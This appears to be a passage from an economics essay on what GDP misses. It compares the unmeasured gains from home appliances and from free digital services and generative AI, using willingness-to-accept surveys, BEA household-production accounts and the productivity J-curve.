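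Time saved at home probably helped women move into paid work, but the claim that it explains more than half of the rise among married women assumes that housework fell much more than the diaries show. Demand for educated workers outside the home better explains who took jobs first and when, although Vidart's estimate of its effect stops in 1940, before most of the rise among married women. No study yet gives a reliable estimate of how much each cause contributed over the whole century.

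## How much of the gain from home appliances did GDP miss?

GDP included what women produced in paid jobs, but not the meals, clean clothes and free time that families gained at home. Statisticians can estimate the missing output by treating a household as a small firm that sells its services to itself. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis has published such estimates for nearly 30 years, but its method leaves out most of what appliances contributed.

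### Putting a price on housework

*Accounting for Household Production in the National Accounts* (Bridgman, Craig and Kanal, 2022) explains how the bureau values household production. The bureau multiplies the hours recorded in time diaries by the wage of paid household workers such as nannies, then adds the cost of using household equipment. That cost is the equipment's loss of value over the year plus a return on the money invested in it.

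value of home production = (hours × wage) + cost of using equipment

In 2020 Americans spent 308 billion hours on unpaid work such as cooking, cleaning, childcare and shopping. At $12.71 an hour, that work was worth $3.9 trillion. Cars, appliances and other durable goods added $1.4 trillion, for a total of $5.3 trillion in a year when GDP was $20.9 trillion.

The estimate depends heavily on the wage used to value household work. Every extra dollar an hour adds $308 billion, or about 1.5 per cent of GDP. Between 2019 and 2020 the estimated value of the hours rose by 19 per cent, although the number of hours rose by less than 3 per cent, because household workers' pay jumped from $10.93 an hour. Bridgman and colleagues think families stuck at home may really have valued a clean house more, but they accept that the pandemic made the figures less certain.

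### Why the estimates miss the machine

In this invented example, a family spends six hours a week washing 20 pounds of clothes by hand. Hiring someone to do the work would cost $10 an hour. The family then buys a washing machine that costs $5 a week to own and washes three times as fast.

| Method | Hours a week | Clothes washed, pounds | Estimated value of home production |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 6 | 20 | $60 |
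| Machine, same amount of washing | 2 | 20 | $25 |
| Machine, same hours | 6 | 60 | $65 |

If the family keeps working six hours, it has three times as many clean clothes, but an estimate built from hours and wages rises by only 8 per cent. If it takes the gain as free time, the estimate falls by 58 per cent, although the clothes are just as clean. Bresnahan and Gordon (1996), in *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"*, point out that a family may take the whole benefit as cleaner clothes. The estimate then shows almost no gain.

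A good price index would solve the problem. Washing costs the family $3 a pound by hand and not much over $1 by machine, so dividing each estimated value by the matching cost per pound gives the right amount of washing. But statisticians have no such index for work done at home. To remove inflation, Bridgman and colleagues use the price index for market services, which amounts to assuming that the cost of home laundry changes at the same rate as the price of those services.

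The most relevant estimates of productivity in the home are in *Home Productivity* (Bridgman 2013), which calculates that labour productivity and total factor productivity in American homes both rose rapidly after the Second World War and slowed after the late 1970s. The timing fits the spread of automatic washing machines and dryers. However, if an hour of housework is valued at the market wage and its price is assumed to follow that of market services, measured output per hour rises whenever wages grow faster than those prices, whether or not households buy machines. The estimates may therefore reflect productivity in paid services more than the effect of washing machines.

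Statisticians could instead value what the home produces by multiplying the quantity of each household service by what a business charges for something similar. United Nations guidance offers this method as an alternative where there are no time diaries. If a laundry charges $3 a pound, the 20 pounds a family washes by hand each week are worth $60, and the 60 pounds it could wash by machine in the same hours are worth $180. This method captures the gain, but it requires records of how much washing families did, and hardly any exist for the early twentieth century.

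### The accounts since 1965

The official estimates go back to 1965:

| | 1965 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, $ billion | 742 | 20,894 |
| Unpaid hours at household workers' wages, $ billion | 222 | 3,915 |
| Services of durable goods, $ billion | 55 | 1,402 |
| GDP including home production, $ billion | 1,020 | 26,211 |
| Increase in GDP from including it, % | 37 | 25 |

Including home production lowers average growth over the period from 6.3 to 6.1 per cent a year, before removing inflation. One would expect the opposite if GDP had missed a large and growing benefit at home. Bridgman and colleagues attribute the lower figure to women moving into paid work, which shrank unpaid work relative to the market economy. Their accounts include the fall in hours of housework but not any increase in what each remaining hour produced. The accounts also start too late to cover the main change, since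 most families already had a washing machine by 1965.

In the latest figures, for 2024, home production is 16 per cent of the combined total, equivalent to adding 19 per cent to GDP (Bridgman 2026, *Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics*). This share is not directly comparable with the older ones because the definition now excludes boats and other leisure equipment, as well as the use of cars for commuting, which lowers it by a few percentage points. On the new definition, the share was already down to 18 per cent in 2003, so it has fallen only slowly since.

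Home production is a much larger share of consumption than of GDP, at 30 per cent, partly because the consumption figure includes ingredients and other materials, which makes a home-cooked dinner comparable with a restaurant meal. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Expanded Indicators in U.S. Household Production Statistics* adds that households produce only services for consumption, while GDP also includes investment and government services.

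### Laundries and restaurants

GDP can also move in the wrong direction when work crosses the production boundary. In the next example, again with invented numbers, a family stops using a commercial laundry and buys a washing machine, then some years later starts eating out once a week instead of cooking.

| Cost per year | Commercial laundry | Own machine | Dinners at home | Dinners out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
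| Bought services | $1,000 | $0 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Groceries, soap, power and the machine | $0 | $100 | $700 | $0 |
| Total in GDP | $1,000 | $100 | $700 | $2,000 |
| Unpaid time at $10 an hour | $0 | $700 | $800 | $0 |
| Total including unpaid time | $1,000 | $800 | $1,500 | $2,000 |

The table spreads the machine's price over its life. When the family stops using the commercial laundry, recorded spending on services falls by $1,000 a year and GDP falls by an average of $900, at least until the laundry's workers find other jobs. The clothes are as clean as before, and the family is $200 a year better off after counting the value of its own time. When the family starts eating out, GDP rises by $1,300, but total production rises by only $500, because the restaurant has replaced $800 of unpaid cooking.

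The input-based method also mismeasures the washing. It counts a cheaper way of doing a job as less output, so it shows a fall from $1,000 to $800 even though the amount of washing is the same.

As families bought washing machines, laundry moved from businesses into the home. Cowan writes in *Invention & Technology* that no-iron fabrics added to this shift in the early 1960s, when people began washing shirts and sheets they had once sent out. GDP therefore understated growth in laundry in those years. Some housework later moved from the home to the market, but Bridgman's *A Disaggregated View of Household Production Trends* (2023) finds that cooking was the only household service to do so significantly between 1965 and 2021. Apart from cooking, then, families mostly did not replace the housework they gave up with paid services. They either did it faster or did less of it, and accounts based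 on hours don't show which.

### Gordon's case and the price of light

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argues in *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that real GDP greatly understates how much American living standards improved between 1870 and 1970. He says this is because GDP leaves out many things people care about, such as health and freedom from drudgery, and because price indexes overstated inflation. For example, there was no consumer price index for cars until the mid-1930s, when cars had already been improving for decades.

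Gordon thinks that both errors became smaller after 1970, as inventions affected a narrower part of life and statisticians got better at adjusting for quality. In official figures, output per hour grew faster in 1920–70, at 2.8 per cent a year, than in the decades before or since. If Gordon is right, the true difference is larger than those figures show.

Lighting, the first use most homes had for electricity, shows how a price index can go wrong. The economist William Nordhaus measured the price of light rather than the price of lamps or fuel. A candle gives off 13 lumens of light, according to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, so burning one for an hour provides 13 lumen-hours.

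Suppose 1,000 lumen-hours of light cost $1 from an oil lamp and 20 cents from an electric bulb. Both prices rise by 5 per cent the next year, and households switch to electricity. A statistician who tracks the price of oil before the switch and the price of electricity after it reports that lighting became 5 per cent more expensive. This method assumes that electric light was cheaper only because it was worse. A household that switched now pays 21 cents for light that used to cost $1, a fall of 79 per cent.

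Nordhaus, as summarised by Bresnahan and Gordon, estimated that the price of light in 1992 was about a three-hundredth of its 1800 level, before adjusting for general inflation. An index based on the price of energy would have overstated the change in the price of light by 3.6 per cent a year. Over 192 years that compounds to a factor of almost 900, so the index would have shown light becoming about three times as expensive.

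Even an error this large adds little to measured inflation if people spend little on light. If light takes up 1 per cent of a family's budget, overstating its price growth by 3.6 percentage points a year overstates total inflation by less than 0.04 points. The total error is large only if many other prices are wrong as well.

Nordhaus therefore guessed at the errors for other goods, based on how much technology had changed them. Official figures show real wages rising 13-fold between 1800 and 1992. His lower guess makes the increase 40-fold, and his higher guess 190-fold. The economist Charles Hulten worked out what these figures imply about average income in 1800. In 1991 prices, it would have been $1,300 a year on the official figures, $430 on the lower guess and $90 on the higher one. It is hard to see how anyone could have lived on $90 a year, or 25 cents a day, and Bresnahan and Gordon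 say that the estimates "strain credulity".

They suggest two reasons why such figures come out too large. People value extra light less as they get more of it, and the calculation applies modern tastes to the past. People in 1800 had arranged their lives around daylight and would have missed electric light less than we would.

Bresnahan and Gordon's thought experiment gives a more moderate result. They ask whether you would rather spend $1,000 on goods from the 1893 Sears catalogue, at its original prices, or from the 1993 one. Official price indexes imply that a person in 1993 needed more than ten times as much money to live as well as in 1893. Bresnahan and Gordon did not survey anyone, but they guess that most people would put the figure at three, five or seven times. An answer of five would mean that the indexes overstated inflation by about 0.7 percentage points a year.

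### Water, sewers and medicine

Gordon includes clean running water, waste disposal, indoor bathrooms and the fall in infant mortality from 22 per cent in 1890 to below 1 per cent among the more important gains that GDP missed. None of these is an electric appliance, so one could accept his account of living standards and still think that GDP missed little of the gain from washing machines.

Crafts (2016), in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, estimates the value of longer lives. He multiplies the fall in the death rate, adjusted for age, by the value of preventing one death, which he sets at 178.8 times GDP per person, or $9.2 million in 2012. If one fewer person in every thousand dies each year, the gain is

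0.001 × 178.8 = 0.18, or 18 per cent of GDP per person

American death rates fell by several times that much in the first half of the twentieth century. Gordon reports that the adjustment triples growth in GDP per person in both 1900–29 and 1929–50.

Crafts bases the value of a life on recent evidence, assuming that Americans in 1900 would have given up the same share of their income for a safer life as Americans do now. If poorer people would give up a smaller share, the adjustment is too large. But halving the value of a life would still leave growth at roughly double the conventional rate.

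Some of the health gain did come from work and equipment in the home. Mokyr and Rebecca Stein argue that much of the fall in mortality in the four decades before the First World War came from the discovery that germs cause disease. Families responded by buying more soap and changing their habits, so part of the benefit came from housework. Lewis also found that electricity reduced infant mortality on farms. But appliances can't have been the main cause of falling mortality before 1929, because most homes still had no electric washing machine.

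### A rough range for the missing gain

The 1965 accounts can be used to estimate how large the gain from appliances might have been. Unpaid hours that year were worth $222 billion. Housewives spent nearly two-thirds of their housework on cooking, cleaning and clothes, the jobs that appliances changed most. If the same share applied to all unpaid hours, this work was worth about $141 billion, or 19 per cent of GDP. The gain also depends on how much more an hour of this work produced in 1965 than in 1900, which nobody knows.

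Suppose that it produced twice as much. With the old methods, the same hours would have yielded half the output, a loss of about $71 billion at 1965 costs. But a family that wanted the full 1965 output would have had to work twice as long, at an extra cost of $141 billion. The gain depends on whether we value the additional output at the new cost or the old one, and the difference grows with the improvement:

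| Output per hour, 1900–1965 | Gain at the new cost, % of 1965 GDP | Gain at the old cost, % of 1965 GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 10 | 19 |
| Rose fivefold | 15 | 76 |

Spread over 65 years, these gains would add 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points a year to growth. The top of the range is almost certainly too high, because no family would have done as much washing and cleaning as it did in 1965 if the work had taken five times as long. GDP also includes what families paid for the machines, so it captures some of the gain. But the calculation leaves out the relief from exhausting work, which may have been the main benefit for many women.

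Even 0.9 points is far less than the gain from lower mortality. GDP per person grew by about 2 per cent a year in the first three decades of the century, and counting lower mortality triples that rate, adding about 4 points. The reply to Gordon is therefore right about appliances, but his wider claim still holds because it rests mostly on health.

GDP probably missed a substantial gain from appliances, perhaps a tenth of GDP or more by 1965. A precise figure would require knowing how much washing, cooking and cleaning was done in American homes in 1900.

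## How much of the gain from free digital services does GDP miss?

Most users pay nothing for web searches, online maps, social networks and chatbots, though they value them. As with home appliances, GDP includes what people spend on devices and internet subscriptions but little of the benefit they get from using these services.

GDP leaves out benefits that people get from free digital services, but estimates of the missing amount vary enormously. Economists never designed GDP to include these benefits. Simon Kuznets, who helped to create the American national accounts, warned in 1934 that the accounts were a poor guide to a nation's welfare. The evidence is mostly against the separate claim that statisticians undercount real output, which would mean that the productivity slowdown after 2004 was at least partly an illusion.

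### Why the error would have to grow

Suppose official productivity growth falls from 2.5 to 1 per cent a year, and statisticians miss half a point of growth every year. True growth then falls from 3 to 1.5 per cent, so the slowdown is still 1.5 points. True growth would stay at 3 per cent only if the amount they missed rose from half a point to 2 points a year.

Economists had already tried this test on the slowdown of the 1970s. Griliches pointed out that the economy had shifted towards construction, trade, finance and other services, whose output is hard to measure. According to David, their share of private output rose from about 50 per cent in 1947–69 to about 60 per cent in 1969–90, and their labour productivity grew about 1.4 percentage points a year more slowly than that of other industries. The shift should therefore have lowered measured growth by about

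0.10 × 1.4 = 0.14 percentage points a year

David's own figure is 0.13 points, or about 12 per cent of the slowdown. He and the economist Moses Abramovitz then deliberately made extreme assumptions: a large error in the price indexes for these industries and none elsewhere. These assumptions also explained only 12 per cent of the slowdown.

David thought new products might also have made the error grow. Statisticians often add a product to their price indexes only after its price has fallen a long way, so they miss the fall. By his rough estimate, the share of products on supermarket shelves that were new rose from 9 to 46 per cent between 1975 and 1992. He did not estimate how much growth this hid, and he suspected each new product was a smaller improvement than earlier ones had been.

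### Two or three trillion dollars of missing output

*Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson 2016) calculates that GDP in 2015 would have been about $2.7 trillion higher, or $8,400 per person, if productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 rate. *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?*, in Chicago Booth Review, updates the figure to $3 trillion for 2017. If mismeasurement explains the whole slowdown, Americans must have gained that much in unrecorded benefits since 2004, on top of any they already had. Syverson looks for these benefits in four ways.

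If digital products caused the error, countries that make or use more of them should have had larger slowdowns. Nearly all rich countries had a slowdown, but its size was unrelated to the share of homes with broadband or to the share of output from IT industries. This test isn't very sensitive, though, because it covers only about 25 countries. Within its margin of error, a country with broadband in 70 per cent of homes could have had a slowdown almost 0.7 points larger than one with broadband in 30 per cent.

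Syverson also updates other economists' estimates of the consumer surplus from internet access, on the grounds that most of the new services require it:

| Method | Surplus in 2015, $ billion | Share of the missing $2.7 trillion, % |
|---|---|---|
| Households switching from dial-up to broadband | 17–26 | about 1 |
| Other studies of demand for broadband | 54–132 | 2–5 |
| Time spent online (increase since 2004 only) | 842 | 31 |

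The last estimate uses a method from Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow. Syverson values 10.8 hours of leisure a day at the average after-tax wage of $21.90, or about $86,300 a year. He adds $42,100 of disposable income to get a "full income" of $128,400 per person. Goolsbee and Klenow's highest estimate of the internet's value is 3 per cent of full income, or about $3,850 a year for each person with access. Syverson multiplies this by the number of people who gained broadband after 2004. The total still falls far short, even though he chooses generous assumptions throughout, such as valuing every free hour at the full wage.

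The digital industries were also too small to have produced the missing output. Computer makers, software and media companies, telecoms firms and internet businesses together accounted for 7.7 per cent of GDP in 2004, and their real output grew by about $545 billion by 2015. If they had also produced the missing $2.7 trillion, their output would have grown by six times the recorded amount, and their output per worker would have risen by 363 per cent in 11 years. Productivity in durable-goods manufacturing, which led the 1995–2004 boom, rose by 83 per cent. This is the most persuasive of the four tests, although some of the unrecorded gains could have been in other industries.

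Syverson also compares GDP with gross domestic income, which should equal it because one person's spending is another's income. Since 2004 measured income has exceeded measured spending by an average of 0.4 per cent of GDP. Some economists attributed this gap to companies paying staff to make products that the companies then gave away, but the gap opened in 1998, during the productivity boom, and was associated with high profits rather than high pay. The explanation was already weak because advertisers pay for most free services, and GDP includes that spending indirectly, in the price of the advertisers' own products.

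### Correcting the price indexes

In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) correct large errors in the official figures. Prices of computers, communications equipment and software fell faster than the official indexes showed, and for some products the error grew after 2004. Yet the corrections make the slowdown in labour productivity slightly larger.

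This is because America was making fewer of these products. Suppose, with invented figures, that computers are 3 per cent of output during the boom and the price index understates their annual price fall by 6 percentage points. Correcting the error adds 0.03 × 6 = 0.18 percentage points to growth. After the boom, the index understates the price fall by 8 points, but computers are only 1 per cent of output, so the correction adds 0.08 points. The corrections raise growth in both periods but make the slowdown between them 0.1 points larger.

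Byrne and colleagues also adjust for online shopping, faster internet connections, imports and new methods of drilling for oil and gas. These adjustments are too small to alter the result. The slowdown in total factor productivity (TFP) also hardly changes. It was severe in retailing, wholesaling and most of manufacturing, where statisticians measure output fairly well.

For free services themselves, Byrne and colleagues make almost no correction, because they regard the benefit as home production. They follow the economist Gary Becker, who argued that households combine bought goods with their own time to make what they actually want. A family buys a football and spends an afternoon playing with it, or buys a phone and spends an evening watching videos. Its full spending is

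money spent + (hourly wage × hours not spent working)

GDP counts the money people spend but not the time. Using a free service mainly takes time, so GDP misses most of its value.

Erik Brynjolfsson and Joo Hee Oh estimated the gain from free digital services in 2002–11 in two ways. Using the time people spent online, they found that free services added an average of $25.2 billion a year to consumer surplus, equivalent to an extra 0.3 percentage points of business productivity growth. Using only what people paid for better internet connections, they found $2.7 billion a year, or 0.02 to 0.03 points. Byrne and colleagues would count only the smaller figure as output. Even adding the full 0.3 points to growth after 2004 would make up only about a sixth of the slowdown in labour productivity.

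The argument that mismeasurement explains most of the slowdown therefore fails even on generous assumptions. The official figures could still be inaccurate. Firms' unrecorded investment, which the productivity J-curve describes, is a separate possible source of error.

### Counting free content at cost

Statisticians could count some free services in GDP without asking how much people enjoy them. *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI* (Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik, 2026), a working paper from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, treats each service as barter, in which the user gets content in return for watching advertisements or handing over personal data. The paper values the content at what it costs to produce, as statisticians already do for government services. Its results are not official estimates.

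The free content includes television and newspapers paid for by advertising, as well as company websites and the free versions of chatbots, which are treated as marketing for the paid versions. This content was worth $1,489 billion in 2025. Only the part that households use adds to GDP. If a salesperson uses a free chatbot to translate a customer's question, the translation is an input to the sale, and counting it leaves total GDP unchanged.

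Including free content raises annual real GDP growth by 0.04 percentage points in 1929–95, 0.09 points in 1995–2022 and 0.22 points in 2022–25. Nakamura and colleagues attribute the first increase to the internet and the second to AI. The growth that GDP misses rose too late and by too little to explain the productivity slowdown, since their correction to TFP growth was 0.04 points a year in 2001–07 and 0.07 points in 2010–16.

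The jump after 2022 depends heavily on a price index for AI, and nobody knows how the price of a fixed amount of AI has changed from year to year. Nakamura and colleagues use the size of the datasets used to train AI models, which has doubled every eight months, or grown 2.8-fold a year. They treat this growth as a fall of about 65 per cent a year in the price of AI software. They average this with the price of cloud computing, which has been roughly stable, and estimate that the price of AI content fell by 41 per cent a year in 2022–25.

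But a model trained on twice as much data is not necessarily twice as useful, and models have also improved for reasons other than data, so the 0.22 points could be too high or too low. Most of the effect of free content comes from price indexes of this kind. Over 2015–25, free content added 0.15 points a year to real GDP growth but only 0.03 to growth before adjusting for inflation.

### Paying people to give something up

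Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Gannamaneni (2018), in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, propose large online surveys to measure directly how much users would miss a service, which can't be inferred from the cost of producing it. The surveys aim to find people's willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which they would give up a good for a set time.

Each participant gets one offer, such as $20 to stay off Facebook for a month, and says yes or no. The researchers set the amount at random, so the share of people who refuse each amount gives a demand curve. In the better experiments, some participants have to do what they chose.

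*GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson 2025), a conference presentation, describes an experiment with 40,000 people in 13 countries, run with Facebook's owner, Meta. Participants were offered between $5 and $100 to leave Facebook for a month, and each had a 1 in 50 chance that the researchers would enforce their choice. About 400 people did leave and were paid. The median value people placed on Facebook was $31 a month, ranging from $11 in Romania to $57 in Norway. Similar experiments in the United States in 2016–17 had found about $38.

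Researchers can't easily stop someone from using a search engine, so for goods like that they ask people which item on a list they would miss most and which least. They then use the Facebook results to convert the rankings into dollars, so any error in the value of Facebook affects all the others. By this method, ten popular digital goods, including Google Search, YouTube and WhatsApp, are worth $1.29 trillion a year to Americans.

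This estimate is higher than the largest one Syverson considered, which suggests that older studies of broadband put the welfare gain too low. It still doesn't explain the productivity slowdown, because it is a total rather than an increase since 2004, when people were already using Google and Amazon, and most of it is not market output.

### From valuations to growth

GDP-B (the B stands for benefits) turns such valuations into a growth rate. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *GDP-B*, published the full method. In its simplest form, it adds the value of free goods to market income:

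GDP-B growth = (market income + value of free goods this year) / (market income + value of free goods last year) − 1

In this invented example, a free service worth $500 a year to each person appears in year 1, and there is no inflation:

| Year | Market income | Value of free service | Growth of market income | GDP-B growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | $0 | – | – |
| 1 | $51,000 | $500 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
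| 2 | $52,020 | $500 | 2.0% | just under 2.0% |

The service adds a full percentage point to growth in the year it arrives and nothing after that, although people continue to enjoy it. Free services add to growth every year only if they keep improving or reaching more people. A very large consumer surplus can therefore require only a small correction to growth.

Brynjolfsson calculates that Facebook added 0.68 percentage points to welfare growth in total over 2003–17, raising the annual rate from 1.83 to 1.87 per cent. In an earlier manuscript of the GDP-B paper, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) give a range of 0.05 to 0.11 points a year for Facebook and about 0.63 points for improvements in smartphones.

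The smartphone figure is also big enough to matter to the debate about output. People buy phones, so a price index that misses a better camera understates real GDP. But a price index is meant to measure what buyers pay for extra quality, while GDP-B measures everything the quality is worth to them, so most of the 0.63 points may be surplus that GDP would leave out anyway. Statisticians also made similar mistakes before 2004. Byrne and colleagues note that mobile phones entered the consumer price index about a decade after they went on sale, when their price had already fallen by around 80 per cent.

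### The value of generative AI

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab used the same approach for generative AI. In its paper of April 2026, each American user got an offer of between $1 and $500 to give up all AI tools for a month. The team fitted a curve to the answers:

chance of accepting an offer of p dollars = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln p))

Here α and β are numbers chosen to fit the data. The median value is the offer that half of users would accept. The mean is the area under the demand curve from $0 to $500. The curve's height at each price is the chance that a user would refuse that offer.

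| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value per user, $ a month | 98.00 | 124.50 |
| Median value per user, $ a month | 3.39 | 11.48 |
| Users, millions | 98.8 | 115.3 |
| Consumer surplus, $ billion a year | 116.2 | 172.3 |

The total for March 2026 is

$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 months = about $172 billion a year

This is just over 0.5 per cent of GDP. It is about 12 times the $14.2 billion that consumers worldwide were expected to spend on these tools in 2025, so users appear to get far more of the value than the companies do.

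The mean is almost 11 times the median. If every user valued the tools at the median of $11.48, the total would be $16 billion. The mean is still the right figure for calculating a total, because it includes the people who value the tools most. But the total then depends on a small group whose valuations are the hardest to measure precisely.

About 12 per cent of respondents turned down even $500. The calculation treats them as if they would have accepted that amount, so they contribute about 0.12 × $500 = $60 of the $124.50. If the researchers had offered up to $1,000 and all of these people had still refused, the mean would have risen by at least $60 and the total to about $255 billion. The cap therefore makes the estimate cautious, but the estimate also depends largely on the top price the researchers chose.

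No respondent would actually lose access or receive the money, and answers to hypothetical questions can be careless or exaggerated. But in the Facebook experiments, people asked for more when the choice was real, so the AI figure could be too low. People also usually demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it, so a survey that asked what people would pay for AI would probably find a smaller surplus.

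Results from the same group of researchers also vary widely. Brynjolfsson's preliminary figures, from surveys in December 2024 and March 2025, put the median value of ChatGPT alone at $25 a month. A small survey in December 2024 found a median of $0.52 for all AI tools. Losing all AI tools should be at least as bad as losing ChatGPT, so differences in the samples or the questions must account for much of the gap.

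Some of the $172 billion may also be in GDP already. Nearly half of respondents used AI for work, and they valued it more than other users did. If a chatbot helps an accountant finish more tax returns, GDP includes the extra returns. Adding the accountant's whole valuation of the chatbot to GDP would count part of the benefit twice.

Between the first two surveys, the surplus grew more from higher valuations than from new users. It then rose to $183 billion between March and July 2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds that all of this later growth came from new users, while the average valuation fell slightly. One quarter's change is too little to show a trend, but growth from new users can't continue indefinitely.

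### Social pressure and habit

A person may stay on a social network because all their friends are on it, yet wish it did not exist. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and co-authors tested this with college students who used TikTok and Instagram. They found a positive surplus with the usual method, but a negative one after accounting for the harm of being left out while others stayed.

Suppose each of 100 students would have to be paid $50 to leave an app while the others stay, but would pay $10 to have it shut down for everyone. Adding up the $50 valuations from a choice experiment would give a surplus of $5,000, yet the students would value closing the app at $1,000. The experiment correctly measures what each student would lose by being the only one to leave, but the sum of those losses isn't the app's value to the group.

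This objection is serious for the figures on social networks but weaker for those on search engines and maps, because a map is just as useful to a driver if nobody else has it. Most uses of a chatbot seem more like using a map, although a student might use one mainly to keep up with classmates. The objection also applies to some benefits of home appliances. When schools inspected children's clothes for cleanliness, part of the value of a washing machine was keeping up with other families.

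People may also use a service out of habit when they would rather spend the time on something else, which makes their use a poor guide to its value. Brynjolfsson cites research by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who found that a lack of self-control causes 31 per cent of social media use.

Reducing the surplus by 31 per cent would be wrong, however. The minutes that people regret are probably among the least valuable, so removing them might hardly reduce the benefit. On the other hand, the payment people demand for leaving may include compensation for the discomfort of breaking a habit, in which case the surplus could be overstated by more than 31 per cent. In the 13-country experiment, 92.7 per cent of those paid to leave Facebook were still active users two years later, compared with 92.9 per cent of the others. Those who were paid may have come back because they valued Facebook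 or because they were used to it. Researchers could learn more by making a second offer after a month's break, since people who had lost the habit would ask for less.

### When a free service replaces a paid one

A free digital service can reduce GDP while making people better off, just as a washing machine can when it replaces a commercial laundry. According to Brynjolfsson, people took 80 billion photos in 2000, at about 50 cents each for film and developing, and 1.6 trillion in 2021, at almost no cost per photo. Spending on film disappeared from GDP, and so did most spending on cameras once phones included them. Byrne and colleagues point out that tax software has also moved work from paid tax preparers to the household.

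A chatbot can have the same effect on translation. In a hypothetical case, a family pays a translator $100 to translate a letter, though it would have paid up to $150. The next year, it uses a free chatbot to translate a similar letter and four others whose translations are worth $20 each to the family.

| | Translator | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in GDP | $100 | $0 |
| Letters translated | 1 | 5 |
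| Value to the family | $150 | $230 |
| Consumer surplus | $50 | $230 |

The family's surplus rises by $180 and GDP falls by $100. The net gain to society depends on what happens to the translator, who has lost $100 of income. If she finds no other work, the gain is $80 plus whatever her free time is worth to her. If she finds another job at the same pay, GDP recovers and society gains the full $180. A survey of only the chatbot's users would find a gain of $180 in either case.

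If a business had hired the translator instead, GDP would not have fallen directly. The translation would have been an input to what the business sells, so the $100 the translator lost would become extra profit for the business or lower prices for its customers.

### Appliances and digital services compared

On the rough calculation for 1965, GDP missed a gain equal to 10 to 19 per cent of GDP if appliances had doubled what an hour of cooking, cleaning and laundry produced. The ten digital goods are worth about 5 per cent of American GDP, and generative AI about 0.6 per cent. The gain from appliances seems much larger, but the estimates use different measures. The appliance estimate is based on what the same housework would have cost by the old methods, while the digital estimates are based on the payment people would demand to go without the goods. A family might demand much more than the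 cost of hand-washing to give up its washing machine.

Valued at what they cost to provide, the services of household durable goods were worth $1.4 trillion in 2020, and free content was worth $1.5 trillion in 2025. However, the first figure includes cars, the second includes content that businesses use, and neither measures how much better off these services make people.

Brynjolfsson's preliminary survey of about 33,000 Americans comes closest to a common measure, since it covers both kinds of good. Electricity at home and running water have the highest median values, and refrigerators are near the top. ChatGPT is valued about as much as bananas or museum visits.

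Comparing what people would lose today without each technology doesn't show which one brought the larger gain. Losing electricity would also mean losing computers and chatbots, so the value of electricity includes part of the value of everything that runs on it. Modern families also have no coal stove, ice delivery or neighbourhood laundry to fall back on, so they would lose more without electricity than their great-grandparents gained by getting it.

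Chatbots, by contrast, may look less valuable because they are so new. Most people still remember how to manage without them, and few have rearranged their work or homes around them. A survey in 1900 might have found that families with their first electric light would give it up for little money because they still had their oil lamps. A fair comparison would need valuations of both technologies at the same stage of adoption, and nobody collected them for electricity.

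## Is AI's effect on measured productivity delayed in the same way?

American businesses have had generative AI for about four years. Output per hour has grown faster over roughly that period than in the 2010s, but economists who have studied AI's contribution have mostly found it small. Factory electrification was useful long before it did much to raise measured productivity, so AI's gain may still be to come. The productivity J-curve is the most precise version of that argument.

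### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, give two reasons why a new technology takes time to show up in national productivity figures. Firms need years to install enough of it to matter. They also have to work out what else they need, such as training, new procedures and different jobs, and pay for it. Spending on these changes builds intangible capital. National accounts include the hours employees spend building this capital, but not the capital itself.

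In this invented example, a firm's staff work 100 hours a week and make 100 units of goods. The firm then moves 5 of those hours into redesigning its work around AI. When the redesign is finished, those 5 hours go back into production.

| | Before | During the redesign | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Goods produced | 100 | 95 | 103 |
| Redesign work, valued at cost | 0 | 5 | 0 |
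| Recorded output per hour | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| Output per hour including the redesign | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Goods needed to cover the cost of the new asset | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| True TFP (before = 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.02 |

Recorded productivity falls by 5 per cent during the redesign, although the staff are as productive as before. Afterwards the firm makes 3 more units a week than it did before the redesign. If the redesign, like a machine, has to earn 1 unit a week to cover its cost, only the other 2 are a gain in total factor productivity (TFP). A statistician who doesn't know about this asset attributes all 3 to TFP. Recorded TFP therefore rises by 8 per cent from its low point, while the true gain is 2 per cent.

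Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, turn this idea into a growth-accounting model. Suppose every dollar that firms invest in computers brings with it a fixed amount of unrecorded redesign and training. In simplified form, the error in measured TFP growth is then

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = u × (gI − gK)

Here u is the unrecorded investment as a share of recorded output, gI is the growth rate of investment in the technology, and gK is the growth rate of the stock that firms have built up. The first term is the output that statisticians miss, and the second is the input they miss.

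If u is 2 per cent and investment grows by 40 per cent a year while the stock grows by 15 per cent, measured TFP growth is 0.02 × (40 − 15) = 0.5 percentage points too low. If, years later, investment grows by 3 per cent while the stock grows by 8 per cent, measured growth is 0.02 × (8 − 3) = 0.1 percentage points too high. Steady spending on redesign causes no error in the growth rate, because investment and the stock grow at the same pace.

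Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimate u from share prices. If investors value a company at more than its recorded assets, part of the difference may be intangible capital. With this adjustment for research, software and computer hardware, TFP was 11.3 per cent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above at the end of 2017. Software accounted for most of the J-curve effect and hardware for less. The effect of AI was still small in 2018, but growing.

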